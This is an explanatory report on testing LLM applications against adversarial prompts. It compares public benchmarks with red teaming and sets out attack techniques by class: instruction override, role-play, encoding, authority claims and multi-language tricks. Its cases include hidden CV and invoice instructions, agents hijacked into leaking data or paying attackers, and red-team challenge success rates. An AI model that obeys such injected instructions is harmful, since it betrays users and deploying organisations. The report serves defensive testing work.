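# Combining red teaming and public benchmarks to test LLM applications against targeted adversarial prompts

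## LLM applications, adversarial prompts and the two ways of testing them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An LLM application is a product that an organisation builds around an LLM, such as an airport's customer chatbot or a tool that summarises medical notes. If the application also takes actions through other software, such as sending email or running code, it is an AI agent. Some people try to turn these products against their owners or users with adversarial prompts, which are text or other input written to make an application act against its instructions or safety rules.

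Organisations commonly look for this weakness in two ways before releasing an application. They run public benchmarks, standard sets of known attack prompts with a fixed scoring method, and they do red teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make one particular system fail. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets out both methods in its guide for companies, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

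### What lies between the user and the model

A user's message passes through several parts of an application before an answer comes back. An input filter screens the message and may block it or remove personal details. The application then joins the message to a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions on tone, permitted subjects and information to withhold. Many applications also fetch relevant documents from a database or website and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all of this as one run of text and produces a response. In an agent, that response may be a call to a tool, and the tool's output goes back to the model as more text. An output filter checks the response before the user sees it, or the tool call before it runs.

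Most major developers test their models for safety, but a company that builds on one can't rely on those results alone, because every part surrounding the model can make the application safer or less safe. A filter may stop a request that the bare model would have obeyed. The system prompt also matters. IMDA gives the example of an imaginary assistant for a bank's employees, which gives out a client's home address when its system prompt merely tells it to be helpful, but refuses the same request when the prompt limits it to transaction histories. The testing firm Vulcan examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot and found that retrieval made the answers more relevant but also increased the amount of material that could leak.

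*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report on a trial programme by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, describes work on model safety as necessary but not sufficient because of the context and complexity of applications. The standard depends on the use, since a hospital tolerates far less made-up information from its software than a company does from an internal helpdesk. An application that draws on existing databases and business systems also has points of failure that the model alone does not.

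Testers can treat the whole application as a black box and judge only its outputs, which IMDA calls output testing. If the results are poor, they turn to component testing, in which they examine one part in isolation or switch it off and see what changes. IMDA recommends component tests even when the outputs look fine, since an application can give a correct answer after retrieving the wrong documents.

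### Technique, goal and route

An adversarial prompt usually combines an attack goal, the harmful result the attacker wants, with an attack technique, the way the attacker asks for it. IMDA illustrates the difference with another imaginary bank assistant. The assistant refuses when someone asks for a client's credit card number, but complies when the same person poses as the branch manager and warns of heavy losses unless it provides the number at once. Both requests have the same goal, but only the second uses a technique, a false claim of authority together with urgency.

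Other techniques include role-play, telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, writing requests in code or cipher, switching to a language that the safeguards handle badly, and moving gradually towards the goal over many turns. An attacker can reuse most of these by attaching the same template to almost any goal and trying it on any application, which is a common prompt attack. A targeted attacker instead picks one application and one result and tailors the attack to both.

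In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) sorted techniques into six classes by what each one tampers with: the instruction, its apparent source, how readable it is when inspected, the reason to comply, the situation presented to the model, or the form of the response. They labelled thousands of recorded attacks this way and found that an attack usually combines several techniques from only a few of the six classes.

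They also treat the route by which the text arrives separately from technique and goal. In their notation, a model's input is a context $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user's message and $d$ is data such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool output. The model is supposed to follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ only as material to work on. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the application and types the adversarial text into $u$. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text somewhere the application will later read, so it arrives in $d$ while an innocent person is using the application.

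*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score candidates' CVs. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model may treat that sentence as an order. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, because database software can keep commands separate from the data they operate on. An LLM has no such separation and only predicts the next token from the tokens it has been given.

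The danger is greater when the model can take actions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines agent hijacking as an indirect injection that causes an agent to take harmful actions. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework that simulates settings such as an office workspace and a bank. Each scenario pairs a user's legitimate task with a malicious task that the tester planted in data the agent will encounter. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

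Direct and indirect attacks need separate tests, because a filter that inspects the user's message may never check an instruction that arrives inside a retrieved document. Indirect attacks also occur outside the laboratory. Damianakis and Psounis cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let attackers extract data without a click by the victim, and a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injected instructions at more than 12,000 of them. It is less clear how much damage these attacks do. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, again ranked prompt injection first on its list of LLM risks in August 2026, although the number of recorded incidents was still relatively low, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

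### "Jailbreak" and "prompt injection"

Authors disagree on whether "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" mean the same thing. IMDA uses "jailbreak" as the common name for a direct prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison objected to this sort of usage in a March 2024 blog post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term when they meant the other. Two months earlier, he had criticized the US standards agency NIST for classing jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection.

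Papers that distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection do so in different ways. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments (2026)* and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action (2026)* distinguish them by the attacker's objective. A jailbreak gets prohibited content out of a model, while an injection takes over the application's intended task. *The Promptware Kill Chain (2026)* treats them as successive steps of one attack, in which injection delivers the attacker's instructions to the model and jailbreaking removes the restriction that would have stopped the model from following them.

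Damianakis and Psounis treat injections and jailbreaks as overlapping categories, neither of which contains the other. A user who talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor has bypassed the shop's rules but not the model's safety training, so this is an injection and not a jailbreak. Someone who coaxes forbidden content out of a model that has no system prompt to override has carried out a jailbreak but not an injection.

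This disagreement matters in practice. A test set full of requests for dangerous or hateful content measures whether the model's safety training holds, but not whether the shop's bot will follow the shop's rules. A company that buys a "jailbreak test" should check which of the two it measures. For testing an application, IMDA's division by route is probably the most useful, because the route determines which safeguards can apply.

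### Fixed tests and searches

IMDA divides a benchmark into three parts, much like those of an exam. The dataset, like a question paper, contains the prompts, often with reference answers or criteria for an acceptable response. The metric is the grading scale. The judge, which IMDA calls the evaluator, marks the responses and may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. A rule that looks for the format of a card number takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, but it misses a number that the application has spelled out in words. A model can handle such variation, but its verdicts may change between runs, so IMDA wants human experts to check a sample of them. The usual metric for adversarial prompts is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, counted by a stated rule, that achieve the attack goal.

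An outside body makes a public benchmark for use on many systems, which limits how specific its prompts can be. An organisation can also write a custom benchmark for its own application, with attack goals that matter there, such as getting it to disclose a particular kind of customer record. Both kinds of benchmark are fixed before the test begins, whereas in red teaming the tester chooses each new attempt based on what the application did in response to the last one. An attack that someone revises in this way, or tailors to the target's known defences, is called an adaptive attack.

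Damianakis and Psounis state the attacker's problem in a form that makes the difference between the two methods easy to see. The attacker wants the text $x$ that comes closest to

$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr[\text{Judge}(R, O) = \text{true}],$$

the highest achievable probability that the application's response $R$ meets the attacker's objective $O$. Here $V^k$ is the set of all sequences of $k$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$, and the probability is there because a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an attack only 50 tokens long, there are about $10^{250}$ candidates, so nobody can try them all. A benchmark measures success at a few points in this space that somebody chose in advance. Red teaming moves through the space in search of points where success is more likely.

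Red teamers may be people, who bring knowledge of the field or of the likely attackers, or programs. In a typical automated set-up, one model writes an attack, sends it to the target, scores the reply and uses the score to write a better attack. Without constraints, this loop can produce many variants of the same attack. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the task as a search in which the program must find serious failures within a limited number of prompts, while keeping those prompts diverse and covering several categories of threat.

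"Red teaming" has an older, wider meaning in cybersecurity, where it usually refers to an attack on the whole software stack, including the servers, access controls and connections to other systems. IMDA distinguishes this from content red teaming, which concentrates on what the application produces. For an agent, that has to include what it does with its tools. IMDA also counts harmless but confusing questions as content red teaming, so the testing need not be hostile. Content red teaming does not replace a conventional security test, because an application can do well in it and still have an ordinary software flaw or a poisoned data source.

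### From prompt collections to whole applications

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early testing relied heavily on experts who wrote attacks by hand, which was expensive and hard to reproduce. According to Wei and colleagues, automation began early: in 2022 Perez and colleagues used one model to write test prompts for another, and in 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that strings of characters found by a program could defeat the safeguards of several models at once. Other researchers collected the jailbreak prompts that ordinary users were sharing. These collections were useful, but teams that used different prompts and definitions of success could not compare their results. Standard test sets with shared tasks and metrics followed, including CyberSecEval in 2023 and HarmBench and JailbreakBench in 2024.

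These sets mostly measured models, but from 2025 more of the effort went into testing the products built on them. In February of that year IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired specialist testing firms with organisations that had deployed applications. The pilot required an application that was live or about to go live, an outside tester, and tests of the application itself as well as the underlying model. IMDA drew on the pilot for the guide it issued in January 2026. Testing is still far from standardised, however. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections, containing more than 440,000 distinct attack instructions, and found that none used a standard set of attack categories.

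Practitioners disagree about which kind of test deserves the most trust. Some treat public benchmarks as the baseline because they are cheap to run and test every product against the same known attacks. CAISI represents a second view, that adaptive red teaming is the real test because actual attackers will probe the particular weaknesses of the system they target. IMDA favours a combination built around the application, in which testers adapt public material to the product's own risks and then search for risks the material missed. The most sceptical practitioners hold that no test score can give assurance. David C's position supports this view, since he thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and advises builders to limit what a deceived model can do. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

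## How a targeted attack differs from a common prompt attack

A common prompt attack starts with a technique, while a targeted attack starts with an application and a result that the attacker has chosen. Both may use the same wording, so a tester can't always tell from a prompt which kind of attacker wrote it.

### Common techniques and why attackers can reuse them

IMDA's starter kit lists ten classes of attack technique. In an instruction override, the attacker tells the model to drop the developer's instructions and follow new ones. Role-play puts the request inside a story, or gives the model a character without rules, so that the forbidden answer seems to belong to the fiction. Encoding disguises the request with a cipher, odd spellings or separate fragments, which a filter may miss but the model can still piece together. In persuasion, the attacker tries to get the model to comply by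 flattering it, claiming an emergency or professing a wish to learn. An attacker can also fill the prompt with invented examples of an assistant obeying forbidden requests, which makes the model more likely to do the same.

In another class, the attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually increases the pressure. In a further class, the attacker writes in a language with less training data or mixes languages. The remaining classes include burying the request in a long text or a puzzle, and dictating an answer format with a field for the secret.

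Attackers can reuse these techniques because a template fits almost any goal and exploits tendencies that most models share, such as trying to be helpful. IMDA therefore advises testers to combine the prompts in a custom benchmark with attack templates from public benchmarks. Fifty requests for sensitive data and twenty templates would give a thousand test cases with very little writing.

Attackers commonly reuse text outside the laboratory too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that Damianakis and Psounis cite. The scan and additional results from two search engines for internet servers yielded 15,387 confirmed injected instructions. These came from only 363 templates, and 54 of the templates accounted for 95% of the instances. Because the search relied on a list of 3,963 known phrases, it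 could easily miss injections with original wording, so the real share of reused text is probably lower.

The researchers also tested such injections by having 13 models summarise web pages that contained them. Some smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the structure of the page.

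### What a definite goal changes

An attacker with a specific goal chooses an application based on the data and systems it can access. Most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were aimed at crawlers and data scrapers, but the attempts to extract secrets or run commands were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and transaction systems.

Knowing how the application works also helps an attacker. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a red teaming exercise that IMDA held in January 2026 with simulated applications. One of them, AI-Researcher, summarised any web page whose address the user supplied, and nothing prevented it from fetching addresses inside the company's network. A red teamer who realised this could get credentials for the company's cloud servers by asking for the contents of an internal address, without needing any of the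 common techniques.

A targeted attack can look like ordinary input, which makes it hard to filter. Another simulated application processed images of invoices. The attacker altered some pixels too subtly for a person to notice, but a hidden instruction became readable once the application shrank the image to save computation. The instruction replaced the payee's account number with the attacker's. This attack would be useless against a chatbot that takes only text, and the attacker has to know or guess that the application resizes images.

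A casual user who gets a refusal will probably give up or try another website, but a targeted attacker can learn from the refusal which safeguard blocked the request. IMDA's GPT101 application had strict instructions, a keyword filter and a second model that monitored the conversation, and red teamers had to adapt their requests to get past each layer.

Persistence pays even without revision, because responses vary between runs. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

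$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for ten attempts and 95% for three hundred. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a prompt that fails for a systematic reason will keep failing, but an attacker who revises the prompt may also raise $p$. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless, because an attacker needs only one attempt to succeed. That seems too harsh for an application that locks an account after ten suspicious messages, but about right for one that doesn't limit attempts.

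A targeted attacker also defines success more strictly. IMDA's Vending Machine application could sell drinks through a tool, and red teamers had to make it complete a purchase that it should have refused. A reply that merely agreed to a false discount would not have counted as success.

A test that only looks for a forbidden sentence can miss a real leak or count a false one. In one attempt on GPT101, the application refused to reveal its password, "sunflower", but hinted at growth, beauty and something a gardener might cultivate. IMDA recorded this as no leak, although a patient attacker could probably have guessed the word. If the application had invented a false password, a careless judge might have counted the attack as a success, even though the attacker would have gained nothing useful.

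### Two attackers and one bank assistant

These differences can go into a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can use. Suppose a bank has an assistant that chats with logged-in clients, reads incoming emails, drafts replies for a clerk to send, and can look up client records through a tool. The table describes two imaginary attackers.

| | Curious user | Fraudster |
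|---|---|---|
| Actor | A client who found a jailbreak template on a forum | A criminal who has opened an account at the bank |
| Goal | To see the assistant break its rules | One particular client's phone number and recent transactions, for use in a telephone scam |
| Access | The chat window | The chat window and the bank's public email address |
| Knowledge | The template, and nothing about the application | The client's name and email address, and which questions trigger a record lookup |
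| Budget | Ten minutes and a few attempts | Several weeks and hundreds of attempts |
| Success criterion | Any reply that the bank's rules forbid | Correct data about that client reaches the fraudster |

A fixed test set is a good way to test against the curious user. The tester pairs known templates with a range of forbidden requests, sends each prompt through the chat window, and has a judge check whether the reply breaks a rule. The bank can rerun the set whenever it changes the application.

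To simulate the fraudster, the tester first needs to add a fictional client to the database, with a phone number and transactions that appear nowhere else. IMDA suggests something similar for data leakage, where testers mark a few customer records as confidential and see whether they can get the application to quote from them. A red teamer then receives the fictional client's name and email address, an ordinary account and a limit of, say, three hundred attempts.

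The red teamer might pose as a joint account holder in a chat and politely ask to confirm a number, or send an email that looks like a routine complaint but leads the assistant to put the client's transactions in its draft reply. The judge compares what the red teamer receives with the planted record, and adds up partial disclosures over several conversations. The email attempt succeeds only if the clerk sends the draft, so the test should include the clerk. The tester should also check that real clients can still get their own data, since an assistant that refuses everyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

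The fraudster may well try the forum template first because it is free. The fixed test set is therefore relevant to both attackers, but it covers only the first thing the fraudster might try.

IMDA's guide uses "targeted" in another sense. It calls red teaming targeted when testers define the risk in advance, and open-ended when they probe the application without a set objective. Its main example of targeted red teaming is a 2024 exercise in which experts from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models. They found bias in everyday use, with no attacker involved. So a supplier that offers "targeted red teaming" may mean a search for one type of harm, possibly with well-known templates. A bank worried about the fraudster should ask whether the red teamers will work with the fraudster's goal, knowledge and budget.

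### Targeted attacks can be simple

The Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026, an IMDA exercise held in January, suggests that a targeted attack need not be sophisticated. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries had three hours to extract protected data from seven simulated applications. They attacked each application in English and in a regional language such as Khmer, Thai or Japanese. Success usually meant obtaining a flag, a secret string that the organisers had hidden in the application. The participants had backgrounds in AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology, and had received some training in attack techniques. Everyone solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six people solved all seven in both.

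IMDA sorted the attempts into four classes and calculated the ASR for each.

| Class of attack | English | Regional languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent through language or phrasing | 48% | 59% |
| Changing characters, encodings or data formats | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or local social norms | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a technical or other task | 46% | 47% |

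Many of the successful prompts were simple requests for the secret as part of a game, a language lesson or a piece of documentation. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reported that the applications were far more secure in English, but the rates differed greatly only for changes to characters and formats. Social and cultural attacks worked less often in the regional languages. The comparison is rough, because participants chose their own prompts, and anyone who had solved a challenge in one language knew what to look for in the other.

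IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a short paper of initial observations, reports that a participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract data from one application in English. In Khmer, the application disclosed the data immediately in response to a simple question. The full report, which IMDA released in June, describes the English result as 58 attempts. It also reports that the participant used the same generic prompt in both languages, whereas the earlier paper describes a logical argument in English and a simple question in Khmer.

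The discrepancy matters because 58 techniques would suggest a long process of revision, while 58 tries of one prompt would suggest luck. Luck may have helped in Khmer as well. In the full report, the same Khmer question failed against an application called BabyGPT, then succeeded when only the hidden flag was different. One participant's experience is therefore weak evidence of how much safer the English version was, but better evidence that someone with a definite goal can succeed with an innocent-looking question.

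Participants often needed prompts that fit the application and its language. The Vietnamese team finished its easy challenges within 30 minutes by exploiting gaps in how the applications handled Vietnamese, but the same approach didn't produce comparable results on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Singaporean participants found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English, while a Japanese participant succeeded with a formal request that resembled an administrative instruction.

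Some of the challenges did require technical skill, including the one with the altered invoice. The easy ones may make real products look more vulnerable than they are, since BabyGPT had no meaningful safeguards and all the applications ran on fairly small open-weight models. Still, GovInsider describes a similar weakness in a real application, a chatbot that explains staff benefits at the Thai bank Kasikornbank. When testers asked it in Thai about the stock market, it named specific securities in a way that readers could take for investment advice.

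### Attacks on deployed products

Many of the best-known cases from 2025 and 2026 are demonstrations by researchers. In August 2026 Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa showed that encrypted instructions on a web page could make the Grok assistant send a user's chats and personal information to an attacker. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that Grok still leaked data two months after its developer learned of the flaw. In the same week, a similar attack extracted a password from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

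*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One target was Claude for Chrome, a web browser agent. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a warning from security experts that attackers could hijack the tool to create malicious agents. Such demonstrations show that an attack can work on a real product, but not whether criminals use it.

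Some evidence suggests that criminals are attempting targeted attacks. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam advertisement containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to approve it. The attack was targeted in the sense that its author had a particular kind of application and a financial goal in mind. In *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), Unit 42 wrote that it knew of no confirmed case of the trick working on a deployed ad checker. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler later found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

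Criminals can also buy tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 article by the security company Proofpoint, describes offers on closed forums from about $150 a month. Invitations are especially convenient for attackers because some calendars add them automatically, and an agent may then summarise them before the user has accepted. With such a tool, a fraudster could send an injection to a chosen victim without knowing how to write one.

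Some companies and website owners inject prompts to defend their own services or content. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions, as a measure against abuse, and that the company said it would stop. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of injections that website owners used to try to protect their content or identify bots. Only 13 of the 15,387 instances tried to obtain secrets.

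Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after searching a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. It found many pranks and attempts at search promotion, but few attempts to steal data, and those were crude. Attackers didn't appear to be using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number.

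Unit 42 takes a more alarming view and describes attackers as actively weaponising indirect injection. Its view differs partly because it rates an attack's severity by what the attacker intended and has little information on which attacks worked. It also sells protection against such attacks. The available evidence supports the claim that attackers are experimenting but doesn't establish widespread success.

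We can learn very little about targeted attacks from these web searches. A public web archive would not normally include an email to one bank or a message in its chat window. The text of a web page also may not reveal whether its author works for a criminal group or a state, and a company that discovers a theft may not disclose it. The frequency of targeted attacks is therefore largely unknown. Proofpoint suspects that most criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works well. It expects more of them to attack AI applications as the number of worthwhile targets grows.

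## The case for public benchmarks as the baseline

The evidence on reusable attacks is better than the evidence on targeted ones, and supporters of public benchmarks think an organisation should deal with reusable attacks first. Two of the main supporters are IMDA, whose guide recommends specific benchmarks, and MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and researchers that grew out of a group measuring the speed of machine-learning systems.

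### Why start with known attacks

IMDA argues that a well-designed benchmark covers the "known knowns", the risks a developer can anticipate, including common jailbreaks. Most people who try to misuse an application will probably start with these jailbreaks, because copying a template takes no skill. The web scan by Khodayari and colleagues supports this, since it found heavy reuse of templates, although we can't infer from it what share of attacks on a bank's chatbot would use one. An application that fails against a jailbreak anyone can find on a forum has a problem, however common cleverer attacks turn out to be.

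A fixed test is also easy to repeat. Developers often swap in a newer model, rewrite the system prompt or add a data source, and any of these changes can undo an earlier fix. If the prompts and the judge stay the same, a much worse score afterward is probably due to the change. Two rounds of red teaming are harder to compare, because the second team may be better than the first.

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, suggests making such a test part of release decisions. A company would decide in advance how large a drop in safety under attack it can accept. It would then rerun the benchmark whenever the model changes or a new class of attack appears, and hold back a release if the drop exceeds the limit. The company should run at least some of the prompts several times, as IMDA suggests.

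Shared tests also let outsiders compare systems. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the set of attacks changes between tests, nobody can tell whether the system has improved or the attacks have become easier. MLCommons (2026) also argues for standardising because a company that collected its attacks informally will struggle to explain to a regulator why it tested some and left out others.

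Teams choosing a model can already use such comparisons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques. The index also accounts for whether models answer harmless requests.

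Comparisons don't require a fixed list of prompts, however. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to find out what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A standard procedure can therefore serve the same purpose as standard prompts, although it is probably harder for a small team to set up.

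Small teams have the most to gain from ready-made tests. IMDA notes that an organisation with a fairly common use case doesn't always have to design its tests from scratch. IMDA is gradually adding its recommended benchmarks to Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that also supplies judges to score the responses. But it says the benchmark must represent the application's own context. It recommends no public benchmark for data leakage, because the sensitive data differ between applications. A bank worried about a fraudster seeking one client's records would have to write that part of the test itself.

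### How AILuminate Jailbreak works

MLCommons already had a safety benchmark, AILuminate, which checks whether a model gives harmful answers to plain requests in twelve categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. The jailbreak benchmark measures how much worse the same model does when the requests are disguised.

Version 0.5, a draft from October 2025, starts with 1,200 plain requests, or seed prompts. The testers send these to the model, and a judge, which is another language model, marks each response as violating or non-violating. A program then rewrites every seed prompt with every attack technique in the set, using methods such as role-play, ciphers and translation. The testers send the rewritten prompts to the same model, and the same judge marks the new responses. The headline result is

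$$\text{resilience gap} = s_{\text{plain}} - s_{\text{attack}},$$

where $s$ is the share of responses that are non-violating. Because every technique meets every seed prompt, no technique can look strong merely because the designers paired it with the mildest requests.

Each model also receives two grades from Poor to Excellent, one for plain requests and one for attacks. The grades depend mostly on a comparison with a reference model. A model gets Poor if it gives at least three times as many violating responses as the reference, and Very Good if it gives at most half as many. It can get Excellent only if no more than 0.1% of its responses are violating.

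Goel and colleagues tested 39 open-weight models. Under attack, the average share of non-violating responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, so the share of violating responses roughly doubled. Every model scored worse, 35 fell by at least one grade, and none scored above Good. A smaller trial on five models that accept images found a drop of 25 percentage points with only two techniques.

The drop was fairly even across the kinds of harm, except for sexual content, where the models did badly even without an attack and so had less room to fall. The drop varied far more between techniques. Two had a large effect and one had almost none, although nearly every technique cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points. The average therefore depends heavily on which techniques the designers included, and adding several weak ones would make every model look more secure.

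The judge is another source of doubt. Goel and colleagues checked it on a small set of attacked prompts for which they knew the right answers. It passed 17.1% of the violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones. Suppose that those error rates held for all the responses under attack, and let $v$ be the true share of violating responses. Then

$$0.40 \approx (1-0.171)\,v + 0.297\,(1-v),$$

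which gives a $v$ of only about 19%. The same error rates can't apply to the plain prompts, because a judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of harmless responses would never report a violating share as low as 20%. Either the judge is more accurate on plain prompts than on disguised ones, or the small set was unrepresentative. In the first case, part of the resilience gap comes from the judge and not from the models. Goel and colleagues accept that the judge isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark, but consider its signal stable enough to grade models against each other.

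MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, with public scores, in the first quarter of 2026. In February it instead published the paper by Maple and colleagues, and stated that this was not a benchmark release. Maple and colleagues withheld their results because the judge's accuracy varied between kinds of attack, and an average could hide the kinds it judged poorly. In June the MLCommons website still listed the benchmark as a v0.5 draft, and version 1.0 doesn't appear to have come out by early December.

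The February paper does set out how MLCommons intends to choose attacks. It sorts them into four families by how the attacker alters the prompt: small changes to spelling or wording; encodings; open framings, such as role-play or a false override; and requests assembled from fragments or placed in a particular order. The families are independent of the categories of harm, so a tester can report results by either.

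This scheme assigns each attack to exactly one category, according to its dominant technique. The rule helps different organisations label attacks the same way. But Damianakis and Psounis found that recorded attacks usually combine several techniques, so the rule may attribute a success to one technique when it needed two. The scheme also excludes multi-turn conversations, attacks in other languages, indirect injection and attacks that rely mainly on social engineering. A company would need other tests for these.

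### Tests for filters, models and agents

The security company Lakera built PINT to test detectors, which are filters that classify an input as an injection or as harmless. The dataset mixes injections and jailbreaks with ordinary chats, documents and harmless inputs that look like attacks. For instance, a crude detector might flag a bank client's request that the assistant disregard an earlier question. PINT gives equal weight to attacks and harmless inputs, so a detector that blocks everything scores only 50%. The score measures how well a detector recognises attacks, but not what the application does when the detector misses one.

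Microsoft's BIPIA covers indirect injection. Each test gives a model a harmless task, such as answering a question about an email, along with content in which the tester has planted an instruction. The content may be an email, a web page, a table, an article to summarise or a piece of code, and the instruction may be at the beginning, middle or end. The attack succeeds if the response carries out the instruction. In BIPIA, the model receives the content directly, whereas a finished application finds its own documents and may split them into pieces first. The planted instruction could be left out of what the model reads, or it could be in the one piece that the model does read.

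CyberSecEval 4 is Meta's collection of security tests, which includes a set for prompt injection. Each case consists of a system prompt containing a rule or a secret, a user input that tries to defeat it, and a question for the judge, such as whether the response revealed the secret. To run a case, the tester has to replace the application's system prompt with the one supplied. This is a sensible way to compare models on their own, but in a finished application, replacing the system prompt removes one of the safeguards that the company wants to test.

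AgentDojo, the framework that CAISI used and later extended, comes closest to testing a working product. Besides the office workspace and the bank, it simulates a Slack messaging account and a travel service, and each of the four settings has its own tools. The original 2024 version pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, so it has 240 cases, and the four settings together have 629.

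Code then checks the state of the simulated setting, for example whether money has gone to the attacker's account. This avoids the trouble MLCommons had with its judge, because the check doesn't require interpreting a reply. AgentDojo also records whether the agent finished the user's task.

| Benchmark | What it tests | What it scores | Can a tester run it unchanged on a finished application? |
|---|---|---|---|
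| AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5 | Direct attacks on a model's safety training | Drop in non-violating responses under attack | In principle, through the chat window, but MLCommons hasn't released the attack prompts |
| PINT | Injection detectors | Accuracy on attacks and harmless inputs | No, only on the input filter by itself |
| BIPIA | Instructions planted in content | Share of planted instructions that the model carries out | No, the tester must put the content where the application will read it |
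| CyberSecEval 4, injection set | Attacks on rules and secrets in a system prompt | Share of attacks that succeed | No, the tester must replace the system prompt |
| AgentDojo | Indirect injection against agents | Injection tasks and user tasks completed | No, the agent must work with the simulated tools |

IMDA acknowledges that the public benchmarks for prompt injection may not work as ready-made tests of an application, and recommends them as sources of techniques and goals to adapt. This weakens the argument that benchmarks take little effort, because a team can easily run one on the model it is considering but has to write some material of its own before testing the product.

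### Crossing techniques with goals

The easiest way to adapt public material is probably a grid that combines public attack techniques with goals specific to the application. Suppose a bank's testers take ten techniques from public benchmarks and write twenty goals that would matter to the bank, such as getting the assistant to reveal its system prompt, quote an internal memo, promise a refund or recommend a particular share. One prompt for each combination makes 200 prompts. The testers should also send the twenty requests with no technique attached, to check for the simpler problem of an assistant that complies without a jailbreak.

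Suppose 24 of the 200 attempts succeed, an ASR of 12%. If 18 of the successes used encoding, the input filter probably can't read encoded text, and the bank should fix the filter. If all ten techniques extracted the memo, a better filter probably won't be enough, and the bank should ask why the assistant has access to the memo. The overall rate is 12% either way, so the testers need to look at the rows and columns.

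A full grid covers every combination of chosen technique and goal, which people who write prompts by hand are unlikely to do. It can also correct a bias in which techniques testers think to try. Maple and colleagues found that well-publicised jailbreaks, such as role-play, tend to dominate informal collections, while less visible techniques get little attention. If testers choose their ten techniques from several families, they avoid testing ten versions of the same trick.

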